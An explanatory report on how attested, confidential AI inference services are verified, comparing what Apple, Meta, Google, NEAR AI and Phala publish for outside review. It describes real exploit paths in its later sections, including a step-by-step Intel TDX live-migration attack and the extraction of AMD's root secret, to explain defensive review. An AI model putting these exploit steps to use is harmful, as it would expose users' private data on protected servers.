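# Who reviews the code behind attested AI services: published software, research access and independent inspection

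## What an attestation proves and what it leaves for people to check

When someone sends a question to an AI model on a company's servers, the company can normally read it, because the model works on unencrypted text. Users have to trust any promise the company makes about logging or staff access. An attested AI service runs its model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which software is running there, so that users' devices can check it.

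Apple runs a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for the Apple Intelligence features of its devices. Meta runs another, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp, and smaller companies such as NEAR AI and Phala sell access to AI models on the same principle. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI was testing private inference by November 2026. The signed statement identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe, so someone has to read or test the code to find out.

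### One request, step by step

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised October 2026) has enough detail to follow a single request, such as one for a summary of a user's unread messages.

Before a request arrives, the server starts its software in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, on an AMD processor with Nvidia graphics chips attached. As the CVM boots, a security processor on the AMD chip computes a measurement, a short cryptographic hash that would change if a single bit of the measured software changed. The measurement covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains a hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against that hash before loading it. Software in the main file system then compares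 the graphics chip's own signed report with reference values from Nvidia and checks the containers that hold the application. Each layer checks the next, so all the later checks depend on the first measurement.

The phone now connects through a relay, run by another company to hide the phone's address from Meta, and sends a random number. A program inside the CVM generates a new pair of encryption keys and requests an attestation from the security processor. An attestation is a signed statement of the machine's measurements, and this one also covers the new public key and the phone's random number. The chip signs it with its own key, for which AMD supplies a certificate.

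On the phone, WhatsApp checks that the signature traces back to an AMD root key built into the app. It checks that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out a replay of an old attestation. It also checks that the public key matches, which shows that the encrypted connection ends inside the measured machine, and it rejects firmware below a minimum version.

The next check relies on the transparency log, an append-only public record that Cloudflare keeps for Meta. The log contains the measurements that identify every release, or version of the service's software, that clients may accept. The CVM supplies a proof signed by Cloudflare, so the phone does not have to search the log. The phone checks the signature, the proof's age and a list of revoked releases. If every check passes, the phone encrypts the messages to that machine and sends them.

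The log makes it harder for a service's operator to serve one person a special build, since that build would also need a public entry. How much harder depends on the log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever runs a log could show different histories to different readers, and that catching this takes either independent witnesses or readers who compare their copies. Most such logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that exposes tampering with earlier entries. A footnote in Meta's white paper describes Cloudflare's as a simple log without one, so readers must rely more on Cloudflare's own conduct.

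### How every check can pass while the software leaks

None of these steps examines what the software does. A program that copies every prompt to an outside server has a hash like any other program, and the hardware will sign that hash. A CVM also does not by itself restrict what the software inside sends over the network or writes to disk, as Shiina and colleagues note. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, describes how an operator, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, could build a variant that silently forwards users' input to a third party and present it as a security update. The attestation would be correct, the operator's signature would be genuine, and users would get the same answers as before.

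Ordinary bugs can have the same effect. In November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI used to serve its models, and could then run code on one of the company's servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on 8 November as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. Miller writes that SGLang was part of the code inside the TEE. An attestation of that code would have accurately identified the vulnerable program but given no warning to a user who checked it.

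The measurement can also be incomplete. Before Private Processing launched, the security firm Trail of Bits audited it and found that the system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting to such a file that made the machine load hostile code at start-up and, for example, log every message to a secret server. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the attestation would still have verified. The firm also found that a hostile host could have read the CVM's memory by exploiting a similar flaw in the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. Meta fixed both flaws.

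These two kinds of failure require different kinds of review. A person who studied NEAR AI's published code and configuration could in principle have seen the danger. In WhatsApp's case, every line of the code could have been correct, and the reviewer had to work out which of the machine's inputs the measurement didn't cover.

Either way, reviewers examine the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the privacy promise to hold. How much it includes is partly a design decision. Meta relies on AMD's protections to keep the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, outside it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a 2026 account of running part of its service in Google's data centres, counts every component from the firmware through the host's operating system to the application as part of it. Apple's approach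 is more cautious about what could go wrong, but it gives reviewers more to read.

### Verifiable and verified

Apple made outside inspection a stated requirement when it announced its service in *Private Cloud Compute* in June 2024. The last of the post's five requirements, "verifiable transparency", is that security researchers must be able to verify that the service's privacy and security guarantees match Apple's public promises, and that the software running in production is the same software they inspected. Apple presents this as a step beyond its requirement that guarantees be technically enforceable, because verifiable transparency obliges Apple to give researchers the access they would need to verify those guarantees.

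The post gives a mundane example of what goes wrong otherwise. A new version of a cloud AI service adds routine logging, the logs happen to capture sensitive user data, and researchers have no way to notice. Willison (2024), a programmer who linked to the post on 11 June, raised the same worry when he asked how to make sure that a future code change does not break the privacy.

Meta adopted the term ten months later. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) names verifiable transparency as one of three foundational requirements and defines it as the ability of users and security researchers to audit the system's behaviour and independently verify its guarantees. This definition adds users to the people who should be able to check, but it omits Apple's explicit requirement that they be able to match the inspected software to the running software. The log check in Meta's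 design serves that purpose. Apple kept the verifiable transparency requirement for the part of its service that runs on Google's machines, and Google Cloud also uses the term.

Both definitions concern what people are able to do, so an operator can satisfy them in full even if nobody reads the code. A claim is verifiable if outsiders could check it, and verified if named people have checked it for a named release. The release has to be named because the software keeps changing. Meta releases a new base image for its CVMs every week, and a review of last week's image applies to this week's only where the two are the same.

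Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue that it is enough for code to be verifiable. They consider it impossible for every user to review the code before it runs, since reviews miss serious flaws for years and urgent patches cannot wait. They argue that a permanent public record still deters misconduct, because a dishonest operator would leave evidence that an auditor could find at any later time. This is a good argument for deliberate backdoors, provided the operator believes that someone may look, but it is much weaker for mistakes. Deterrence would not have prevented the flaw in NEAR AI's model server, which was unintentional. A the record may also let auditors assign blame afterwards, but it cannot make prompts private again once an intruder has read them.

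### From a logged release to a checked one

According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), a log entry only makes a release discoverable; the protection depends on someone eventually noticing a problem and raising the alarm. For the entry to help users, an outsider has to obtain the binary, match it to source code, read or test it, and understand it well enough to find a flaw. The operator then has to learn of the flaw and fix it, and clients have to stop accepting the old release.

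Without the binary, an outsider can tell that a release exists and when it entered the log, but has nothing to examine. Operators differ in what they provide and how soon (Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry), so a release may handle prompts for some time before anyone outside can inspect it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) identifies two layers that never become available, the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor. Both are closed, and outsiders cannot rebuild them.

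Matching binary to source requires a reproducible build, which lets outsiders turn the published source into exactly the binary that the hardware measured. Without one, a reviewer may read clean source code while the servers run something else. The transparency framework cites a published audit of Nitro, Amazon's system for isolating cloud machines, which gave no technical guarantee that the audited designs matched those in production. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) includes a finding that the lack of reproducible CVM images hinders third-party review. When a build isn't reproducible, reviewers can analyse the binary directly, which is slower, or trust a build service outside the operator's control that signs a record of what it compiled.

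Someone still has to review the published code, and publication alone does not ensure that anyone will. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a limited number of organisations to carry out audits, because audits take substantial resources. One good review benefits everyone who uses the same release, but if each possible reviewer assumes that another has done the work, all users rely on unexamined code.

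Reviewers can also read the code and miss how it could be attacked. Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had been publishing reviews of NEAR AI's software images since July 2026. By August, Miller reports, teemoon had flagged that SGLang's control routes required no password. It missed that one of those routes could run code, and that a bug in NEAR AI's own proxy let outside requests reach it. The attack still worked, even though the code was public and teemoon had already flagged the lack of a password.

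A correct finding doesn't protect users until the operator acts on it. Phala, another provider, suffered a breach in the same period through a server running in a developer bypass mode. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar problems at Phala, where production traffic passed through software left in such a mode. If a finding is public before the problem is fully fixed, attackers can learn from it as easily as users can.

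Even after a prompt fix, the old release still has a valid measurement and a genuine log entry. Whoever controls the servers could start it again, and a phone that checks only for a log entry would accept it. In its report on WhatsApp, Trail of Bits found that log entries did not expire. Meta now sets expiry dates, on the order of weeks for the base image of a CVM, and publishes a fresh revocation list every three hours. Whether clients should also refuse code that nobody has reviewed is a separate policy question.

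### Who might look

The people who could do this work differ in their access and their motives. Auditors such as Trail of Bits work for the operator under contract for a limited time, often with access to non-public material. Bounty hunters look for flaws because the operator pays for reports of them. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced such a programme in October 2024, along with tools for running the service's software on a Mac. Apple had already given outside auditors and selected researchers early access. Volunteers, including Miller and the independent developers who examine the smaller providers, work from published code and attestations without pay from any operator. Academics can use the same public material, and one of their motives is publication.

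Automated tools can do part of the review. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a log that registers a release only after verifying that particular tools analysed the code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) aims to attest to a program's properties as well as the identity of its binary, for companies that will not disclose their source code. These tools establish only the properties that someone thought to specify. Attackers have new tools too. Miller describes a recent wave of AI-assisted research and exploits against inference providers.

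These reviewers also differ in what they report. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* distinguishes reviewers who report on a component's strengths and shortcomings from those who only raise an alert when they find a bug, and proposes that both sign certificates naming the component and themselves. Most bounty hunters only raise alerts. A hunter who spends a month on a release and finds nothing will usually publish nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish that release from one nobody has examined.

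## What operators publish, to whom and on what terms

What an operator publishes, and to whom, determines which outsiders can look for flaws and affects which flaws they are likely to notice. Apple lets anyone download the binaries of each Private Cloud Compute release and the source code of a few components. Meta gives binaries to researchers it has invited. NEAR AI and Phala publish source code on GitHub, where anyone can read it.

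### What binaries and source code each show

A binary is the form of a program that a processor runs and that the hardware measures. A reviewer who hashes a downloaded binary and finds the hash in the transparency log knows it is the software that was logged, including anything a compiler or build server added. The reviewer can then list the programs inside, read the configuration files (usually plain text) and run the software to watch what it does.

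NCC Group, a security firm that Meta hired, reported a flaw in Private Processing that an outsider with the image and a suitable server could have found without source code. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the kernel log of a running CVM that had switched on a network card offered by the hypervisor. The card had no internet address, but software inside the CVM could still have used it to send user data out. Meta has since blocked such cards.

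Compiling a program into a binary removes the comments and usually many of the names, so a reviewer has to work out from the machine instructions what each part is for. This is slow, and it makes a missing check hard to spot, because the reviewer first has to realise that the check belonged there.

Source code makes the cause of a problem easier to find. The NCC Group team noticed that the main service inside Meta's CVM ran as root, the account with unlimited powers. They traced the setting through a chain of functions in Meta's build files to a default that applied whenever a developer did not choose another account. Someone with only the image might have found the setting in the start-up files, but would not have learned that other services built with the same function would inherit it.

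The firms that audited Private Processing had access to both source code and running systems. Trail of Bits had full access to source code, internal documentation and deployed machines, according to its full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). NCC Group worked from snapshots of two internal Meta code repositories, mainly by reading the source, and did some testing of running systems. Professionals with limited time chose to rely mainly on source code, which suggests that outsiders who have only binaries are at a considerable disadvantage.

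Partial source lets a reviewer inspect the components it covers, but not how the rest of the system uses them. For example, a log filter may work as written while another program sends data out by a different route. Unless the build is reproducible, the reviewer also can't confirm that the published code produced the measured binary.

Full source and a reproducible build close both gaps. Reviewers can then rely on the source and, for each new release, read only the lines that changed. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that fully verifiable transparency would require open-source code and reproducible builds for every artifact. Hess and colleagues, however, advised Meta to publish source wherever possible even without reproducible builds, because it would help independent researchers understand how the CVMs ought to behave. Reviewers can use such source as a guide to the binary and investigate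 wherever the two seem to disagree.

### Apple: every binary and a little source

In June 2024 Apple promised to publish every production software image for Private Cloud Compute, including the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables. A forum post on ComputerBase reproduces the terms. Apple also promised that the images would include unencrypted versions of sepOS, which runs on the chip's security processor, and iBoot, which starts the machine.

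When Apple released its research tools in October 2024, it invited all security and privacy researchers, "or anyone with interest and a technical curiosity", to inspect the software behind its AI service. The tools download the binaries for each release and can run them, provided the researcher has a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

Apple's source release is much narrower. The October announcement named four projects:

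- CloudAttestation builds and checks the attestations of Apple's servers.
- Thimble includes the program on a user's device that refuses to send data to a server whose software is not in the log.
- The program splunkloggingd filters the log messages that may leave a server.
- The srd_tools project contains the code of the research tools themselves.

By April 2025 the repository also contained a component named SecurityMonitorLite and totaled about 1.5 megabytes. Apple's security guide now describes image generation, analysis of home-camera video and agents that call tools, but Apple still offers source code only for certain security-critical components.

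Apple tends to publish source code for the parts that enforce its promises. One example is the log filter, which addresses a danger Apple had raised, that routine logging could accidentally capture user data. Reviewers can read the filter's rules in source, but they have to study binaries to find out what many of the programs it filters would log without it.

The user's device relies on Thimble to decide whether to send data to a server, so a flaw in it could make the rest of the design useless. The WhatsApp app does the same job, but Meta has not published its source code. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta regards the app's code as "publicly available" because anyone can download the executable. They add that verifying the app's behaviour from the executable would take significant work.

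### What Apple's licence permits

Apple releases the source under what it calls a limited-use licence, so that researchers can analyse the service in more depth. Apple states in the repository's introductory file that the publication is "intended for security research and verification purposes only". People may study the code to test Apple's claims, but they may not reuse it in their own products, as an open-source licence would allow.

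Apple's licence may also have a time limit. Saagar Jha, a developer quoted on Michael Tsai's software blog, read it as lasting only 90 days. Jha, who claimed no legal expertise, also thought the terms fit poorly with GitHub's rule that users must be able to view and copy public repositories. GitHub users had made 75 copies of Apple's repository by April 2025. A 90-day limit would matter little to someone looking for a single bug, but more to someone who wanted to keep old versions and follow a component for years.

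Restricting reuse also discourages outside review, because companies that build products on shared code have their own reasons to read it and report faults. NEAR AI and Phala, for example, both build their services on the dstack framework, so when either company finds a fault in it, the other's users can benefit. Apple's terms don't let other companies build products on its code, so they lack this reason to review it.

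### Apple's promises for Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that some of its service would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. It promised to publish all binaries for public inspection, but made no such promise about source code. It also promised public research tools and, through its bounty programme, access to live servers in a research mode. It said it would release an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year.

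Apple's transparency guarantee covers the whole trusted computing base, so to keep its promise to publish "all binaries", Apple has to publish host software and firmware for machines that another company owns. Apple still controls which software its devices will trust, so a release cannot receive users' requests without Apple's cryptographic approval.

Apple also said the new system would gradually reach its full set of protections during a summer preview. Reviewers of an early preview release would therefore learn little about the finished service. Until Apple publishes the binaries for a particular release that runs on Google's machines, outsiders have only Apple's description of that release.

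### Which machines, as well as which software

Even with the complete source code, users can't confirm that a genuine protected machine is running it. To confirm that, they rely on the chip's signature, and therefore on the company that certifies the chip.

On Apple's own hardware, that company is Apple. A commenter posting as mike_hearn, whom Tsai's blog also quoted, argued that this undermines the whole design, because Apple could certify a key generated outside any chip and the resulting attestations would look genuine. An operator that buys its processors from another manufacturer cannot do this, and the manufacturer has little reason to, because it runs no service whose data it could steal. The commenter acknowledged that Apple involves many employees and an outside auditor in the process, but doubted that they would stand up to the company. The commenter gave no evidence that Apple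 has certified such a key, but code review cannot rule out the possibility.

Under its arrangement with Google, Apple requires attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to the service.

Meta's original attestations proved that a request had reached a genuine AMD processor, but not that the processor belonged to Meta. Hess and colleagues warned that an attacker with physical access might extract the secrets of a single chip and then pose as the service. Meta now logs the identities of authorised servers and classes the list as material for outside researchers. Researchers can use it to check which processors Meta has approved, but not whether those processors are in Meta's buildings. Hess and colleagues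 recommended custody records for each processor and, in the longer term, outside verification of the physical protections.

### Meta: binaries by invitation

In April 2025, before Private Processing launched, Meta promised to make its CVM images available to researchers and to publish source code for certain components, including the code that verifies attestations. The October 2026 revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) contains the current rules. It divides the material in the log into five types, none of which is source code. Binaries, revocation lists and the identities of authorised servers are auditable, meaning Meta will release them to "eligible researchers". Models and system prompts are private, and Meta states that the private material includes no code or executables.

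Meta states on its bug bounty scope page, which is older than the October revision, that access to test the system is "by invitation only" and that it gives researchers setup guides and "vetted testing artifacts". Elsewhere, Meta has publicly called for researchers, so people can put themselves forward. Participants must follow the access programme's terms. Neither the scope page nor the bug bounty programme's payout guidelines give criteria for deciding whom to invite.

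Meta's invitation rule is stricter than its auditors had expected. When Bakos Lang and colleagues completed their report in August 2025, the plan was that anyone who accepted some terms and conditions could get the CVM and application images, while models and prompts would go only to third parties under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditors also asked Meta to make fully clear which materials were public, which required an agreement and which nobody outside could see. Requiring an invitation lets Meta leave out a critic or take a long time to reply, and it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how independent the resulting reviews are.

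Invited researchers can check that Meta gave them the right files by hashing each file and looking for the hash in the log. Meta has split the log into separate sections for components such as the base CVM image and the application container, so reviewers can focus on what has changed. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, listed a "Virtual Research Environment" among the topics of their June 2026 conference talk on the service.

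Anyone, invited or not, can query Cloudflare for the latest log entries and the times at which Meta submitted them. WhatsApp users can also turn on a report, off by default, that records their requests along with the attestation, the certificates and Cloudflare's signature. Users can establish from this report which release handled a message, but learning what that release does requires access to the binary.

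### How much of Meta's code outsiders can read

Meta encourages researchers to compare the running system with "open-source reference implementations" in *WhatsApp Private Processing*, its payout guidelines for the bounty. Later on the same page, it says that policy definitions and attestation reference code "are expected to be open-sourced", which suggests that Meta wrote the instructions before releasing the code.

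Much of the software Meta builds on is already open source. The CVMs run a Linux kernel and an operating system based on CentOS, a free version of Linux. They boot with stage0, a small program from Google's Project Oak, and serve models with the open-source program vLLM. The service that issues anonymous credentials to WhatsApp users is also open source.

Meta has changed some of this software, though, and its changes can matter more than the original code. For example, its auditors found a hole in the handling of hardware tables, which Meta closed by adding checks to its version of stage0. The fix isn't in Project Oak's published code, so an outsider needs Meta's modified source or the binary image to confirm that it works.

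Outsiders could not rebuild the images in 2025, even with all the published source code. Hess and colleagues suggested that Meta start with reproducible builds of individual components and work towards the whole. In April 2026 Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained challenging. By then Meta had introduced automated build pipelines that verify where the software came from. These make tampering inside the company harder, but outsiders still can't repeat the build and compare the result.

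### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google began with a commissioned audit. In its technical brief on Private AI Compute, the service it introduced in November 2025, Google links to a public NCC Group review, instructions for a published ledger, the rules of its vulnerability reward programme, and source code from Project Oak, including a library for setting up secure sessions.

This lets outsiders do less of the checking themselves. They can read NCC Group's conclusions about the version it examined in the audit report. The session library shows them how a device and a server set up a protected connection, but not what the server does with a prompt after decrypting it. The brief also refers to Binary Authorization for Borg, Google's internal system for ensuring that only reviewed and approved software runs on its machines. This is a safeguard against a rogue employee, but Google does the checking.

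OpenAI and Anthropic are at an earlier stage. Miller links to white papers on confidential inference from both companies, and OpenAI has begun testing it. Experts can criticise a design in a white paper, and flaws are easier to fix before launch than after. But a white paper doesn't give them a release to examine, so the table below leaves out both companies.

### NEAR AI and Phala: open repositories

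The smaller providers publish the most source code. As Miller describes the intended arrangement, the source code is public, the provider publishes the hashes of the built code, and the hardware's attestation should match those hashes. Public logs keep the attestations and the history of code changes, so an auditor can later work out, without an invitation, what was running on a given day.

NEAR AI also publishes the configuration files it uses to start its models, which can reveal as much as the code. SGLang's source shows that the program has a password option for its control routes, but reviewers needed the configuration file to see that NEAR AI had not used it. The change NEAR AI made in response to the attack is also public, so reviewers can compare the software before and after.

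Even when an operator publishes all the code that runs inside the TEE, reviewers may still lack the code of the systems around it. The attackers who reached Phala got in partly through its monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Some customers also reach these services through a reseller such as Venice, whose server forwards the encrypted prompts and handles anything sent outside the encryption.

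| Service | Binaries | Source code | Who has access, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, in its own data centres | Every production release | Selected components | Anyone; source for security research and verification only |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | All, as promised in June 2026 | None among the June 2026 promises | Public inspection of binaries promised; live research servers through the bounty programme |
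| Meta Private Processing | All binaries that run in the CVMs | Certain components, as promised in April 2025 | "Eligible researchers"; testing by invitation, under programme terms |
| Google Private AI Compute | A published ledger, with instructions | Project Oak code, including a session library | Anyone can read these and the NCC Group review |
| NEAR AI and Phala | Hashes of the built code, with public logs | Code for the protected machines; NEAR AI also publishes configuration files | Anyone |

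Neither Apple nor Meta meets NCC Group's standard that everything be open source and reproducibly built. NEAR AI and Phala come closer, but they are much smaller organisations. Apple's approach still has the advantage that anyone willing to work on binaries can examine an entire release without asking permission.

### Why operators withhold source

When Apple and Meta announced what they would publish, neither explained why the rest of the source would stay closed. Meta does explain why it delays publishing some code. Hardware and software vendors sometimes tell it about a vulnerability in confidence, before other companies have installed the fix. If Meta published the repaired code immediately, in source or binary form, attackers could compare it with the old version and find the vulnerability. This reason applies only to particular fixes, and only until the vendor lifts the restriction.

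Part of the explanation may be practical. NCC Group's team found that Meta's code had many dependencies, some of them private, and the snapshots the team read came from large internal repositories. A company that wants to publish one component of such a system has to separate it from the rest or publish a version that outsiders can't build. Meta's usual framework for structured logs, for example, is not open source, so Meta used OpenTelemetry, a public alternative, for its protected machines. A company can replace a closed dependency this way, but it takes work.

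Commercial secrecy is another likely motive. Apple's licence suits a company that wants people to check its code but does not want competitors to use it. Security teams may also worry that source code helps attackers. The attack on NEAR AI, whose public configuration showed the missing password, partly supports this worry. The argument is weaker once an operator has published its binaries, because skilled attackers can study those too. Volunteers with little time are the most likely to give up without source code.

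The auditors suggested ways to give outsiders some assurance about material an operator will not publish. Hess and colleagues proposed that when an embargo delays the release of an image, a contracted reviewer examine the changes and publicly attest to the result. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested that Meta deposit its private artifacts with a third party, which would make it possible to prove later exactly what the machines had been running. Meta could extend the same arrangement to source code. Users would then depend on the reviewer or the third party, since volunteers still could not check the material themselves.

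## Components that outsiders cannot read

A closed component is a part of the trusted computing base whose source code, and sometimes binary, outsiders cannot obtain. Much of the software that Meta's Private Processing depends on comes from AMD and Nvidia, which keep most of it closed, so outsiders could not read the closed parts even if Meta published all of its own code. Meta also keeps its models and system prompts private.

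### Private Processing, layer by layer

The table lists the layers of Meta's service, starting with the processor, and shows what outsiders can obtain for each. Only researchers Meta accepts can get Meta's own binaries.

| Layer | What outsiders can obtain |
|---|---|
| AMD boot ROM, the start-up code fixed in the chip | Neither source nor binary |
| AMD security firmware | Source for one version, for one processor generation; otherwise binary only |
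| AMD microcode, which controls how the processor carries out instructions | Binary only |
| Nvidia graphics chip firmware | Binary only; some of it never leaves the chip |
| Nvidia kernel driver | Source |
| Nvidia CUDA libraries, which run programs on the graphics chip | Binary only |
| Boot code (stage0) | Source for Project Oak's original; binary for Meta's modified version |
| Operating system | Source for Linux and CentOS; binary for Meta's image |
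| Meta's attestation agent, package loader and remote diagnostics | Binary only |
| Serving software (vLLM and Llama Stack) | Source for the originals; binary for Meta's builds |
| System prompts | Neither |
| Model weights | Neither |

The middle of the stack is the easiest part to read. Below it, AMD's firmware signs the attestation and manages the keys that encrypt a CVM's memory, so a serious flaw there can defeat every check above it. At the top, the model generates replies to users' messages.

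### What the chip makers have released

SEV is AMD's technology for protected virtual machines, and SEV-SNP is its current form. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) divides the AMD code behind it into four layers: the boot ROM, a bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode. AMD (2023) announced that it would publish source code, and a Microsoft executive quoted in the announcement welcomed the release of "portions" of the security firmware. The licence covers only the SEV firmware for Genoa, the fourth generation of AMD's server processors. It lets people assess the code, but AMD accepts no contributions.

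The source in AMD's repository corresponds to a single version, 1.55.25, and AMD has changed its Genoa firmware since that version. In December 2025, for example, it shipped protection against a possible way to run unauthorised code on the security processor. Someone who studies the published source can learn how the firmware works, but can't assume that a server runs the same code today.

Intel has released more. Its equivalent technology, TDX, protects the virtual machines that Apple uses in Google's data centres. In 2023 Intel published the source code for the TDX module, which manages protected virtual machines, and for the programs that load it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Finds Flaws in Intel TDX After Nine-Month Audit* reported that Google was also helping Intel make the code "verifiably buildable". Intel has not released its microcode or MCHECK, a program that checks whether the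 start-up software has configured the machine safely. A flaw in MCHECK could undermine the security of everything that starts after it.

Nvidia publishes the source of its kernel driver with every release, and its confidential computing mode works only with this open version. The firmware on the graphics chip and the CUDA libraries remain closed. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a person answering for Nvidia said they knew of no plans to publish other parts of the driver software.

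In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to work out from outside how Nvidia's protection operates. They studied the H100, the graphics chip in Meta's service, by adding logging to the open driver, intercepting calls from the closed libraries and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. They could not settle which processor on the chip produces the attestation, because the one named in a talk given with Nvidia differs from the one in the patents.

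The team found that the driver encrypts the commands it sends to the chip's control processor but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data unencrypted. A hostile host could read this data to follow the driver's activity, or alter it to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The team also read about 4.2 million register locations on the chip and found that 1,042 still returned values to the host in confidential mode. Nvidia does not document what most of these registers do. The team could not determine whether the route that CUDA programs use to exchange data with the chip protects confidentiality or integrity, because the software is closed.

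### Google's reviews of AMD and Intel technology

Google sells protected virtual machines that run on AMD and Intel processors, and both chip makers have given its engineers access that outsiders lack. Google then published what its engineers found.

The AMD review took several months and covered the security processor in Milan, the generation before Genoa. AMD provided source code, which it had not yet published for any generation, and production chips for hardware tests. Forshaw (2022), who wrote the report with three others, put the total at 19 issues, all of which AMD fixed.

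Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022), in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review*, describe an experiment that shows what access to the source code added. They tried a set of deliberately awkward cryptographic inputs in two ways. When they sent the inputs to a real chip, one crashed the server, which anyone with the hardware could have discovered. They also adapted the source to run on an ordinary processor under a tool that detects memory errors. This exposed a 24-byte write past the end of a buffer in a signature check that runs in the security processor's most privileged mode. A tester might not have noticed this error on a real chip.

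Another finding would have been almost impossible to make by testing. In 2019 Google had reported a flaw that let an attacker recover a secret key by sending the firmware a point that was not on the expected elliptic curve. AMD's fix checked that the point was on the curve the sender named, but not that the firmware would use that curve. The team could not build a working attack because the firmware rejected the large numbers the attack required. An outside tester would have seen the firmware reject those inputs and had no sign that the check was incomplete.

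Aktas, Cohen and colleagues spent nine months on the first Intel review, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (2023). They considered 81 potential attack vectors and confirmed 10 security issues. The most serious would have let untrusted code run in the privileged mode that sets up TDX. Intel fixed everything before the product shipped, so the flaws received no public identifiers. Only people with early access could have found them before release.

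Even this team worked without microcode, low-level hardware documentation or a machine that could run TDX. Intel delivered MCHECK in encrypted form. The report states that "some aspects of the review are based on trust".

Google reviewed TDX again in 2025, after Intel had added 34,862 lines of code to the module. This time the reviewers had a suitable machine, and they used Google's Gemini model to help with the analysis. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the five vulnerabilities they found, one of which gave a hostile host full access to a protected virtual machine. Intel's account of the five-month project, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions.

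The worst flaw was in live migration, a feature that moves a running virtual machine to another computer:

1. The receiving host starts importing the virtual machine's settings and interrupts the import partway through.
2. It calls a different function, meant for creating new virtual machines, with debugging switched on and another setting deliberately invalid.
3. The function rejects the request, but only after it has stored the debugging setting.
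4. The host resumes the import, which does not check the stored settings again. Because debugging is now on, the host can read the machine's private memory.

Intel fixed this by blocking the second function once an import has begun. The flaw affected only virtual machines whose owners had allowed migration, a setting that appears in the attestation.

Valamehr confirms that the code was already public, so finding this flaw required no privileged access. Microsoft and Intel had also reviewed the same version of TDX and reported at least six other vulnerabilities, but this flaw was still in the production release when Google's engineers began their review. Their main advantages in reviewing the published code were several months to spend, Intel staff to answer questions and a machine to test on. They could not read the source code of MCHECK, because Intel did not make it available even to them.

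Researchers have continued to find flaws in the technology Google reviewed. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes how a team at ETH Zurich exploited the way AMD's security processor sets up the table that records who owns each page of memory. Google's team had studied attacks on that table in 2022. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced further TDX flaws that could have let a hostile host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. These flaws affected every Google Cloud virtual machine that relied on TDX until Google updated its servers.

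Google has a strong commercial reason to find such flaws before they harm its customers. Its position is more awkward for Apple's users, because Google runs the data centre and TDX is supposed to protect their data from whoever does. Google's published reports help because other specialists can check the reasoning against Intel's public source, but outsiders cannot do this for the parts that Intel withholds.

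### Checking closed chips from outside

Meta checks Nvidia's firmware mainly by having each CVM compare it with Nvidia's reference values at startup. Meta downloads the values in advance, and the host passes them to the CVM, which shuts down if the firmware does not match. For certain firmware, the CVM also accepts only versions that Meta has chosen to deploy. Gu and colleagues explain that the reference files are signed, so a hostile host cannot substitute its own.

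This comparison detects altered firmware, but it cannot detect a mistake in genuine firmware, because the same company produces both the firmware and the reference values.

Reverse engineering can find such mistakes without the vendor's help, but it may take years. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in how Milan processors decrypt their firmware, without giving technical details. Shen and Qin reconstructed the flaw from the chip's undocumented start-up code and used it to run their own program on the security processor. They then found that AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold the chip's root secret but had not properly stopped it from writing to them. They used this second flaw to recover the secret.

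AMD derives a separate signing key for each firmware version by hashing the root secret repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, a thief who steals an old version's key can't calculate a newer one. Someone with the root secret can calculate them all and sign an attestation that claims any firmware version, which even a client that insists on recent firmware would accept.

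Shen and Qin needed only an administrator's software access to the server. They reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, about five years after AMD's original notice. Google's engineers had examined the same processor generation in 2022 with access to source code, but concentrated on the SEV firmware and its cryptographic library.

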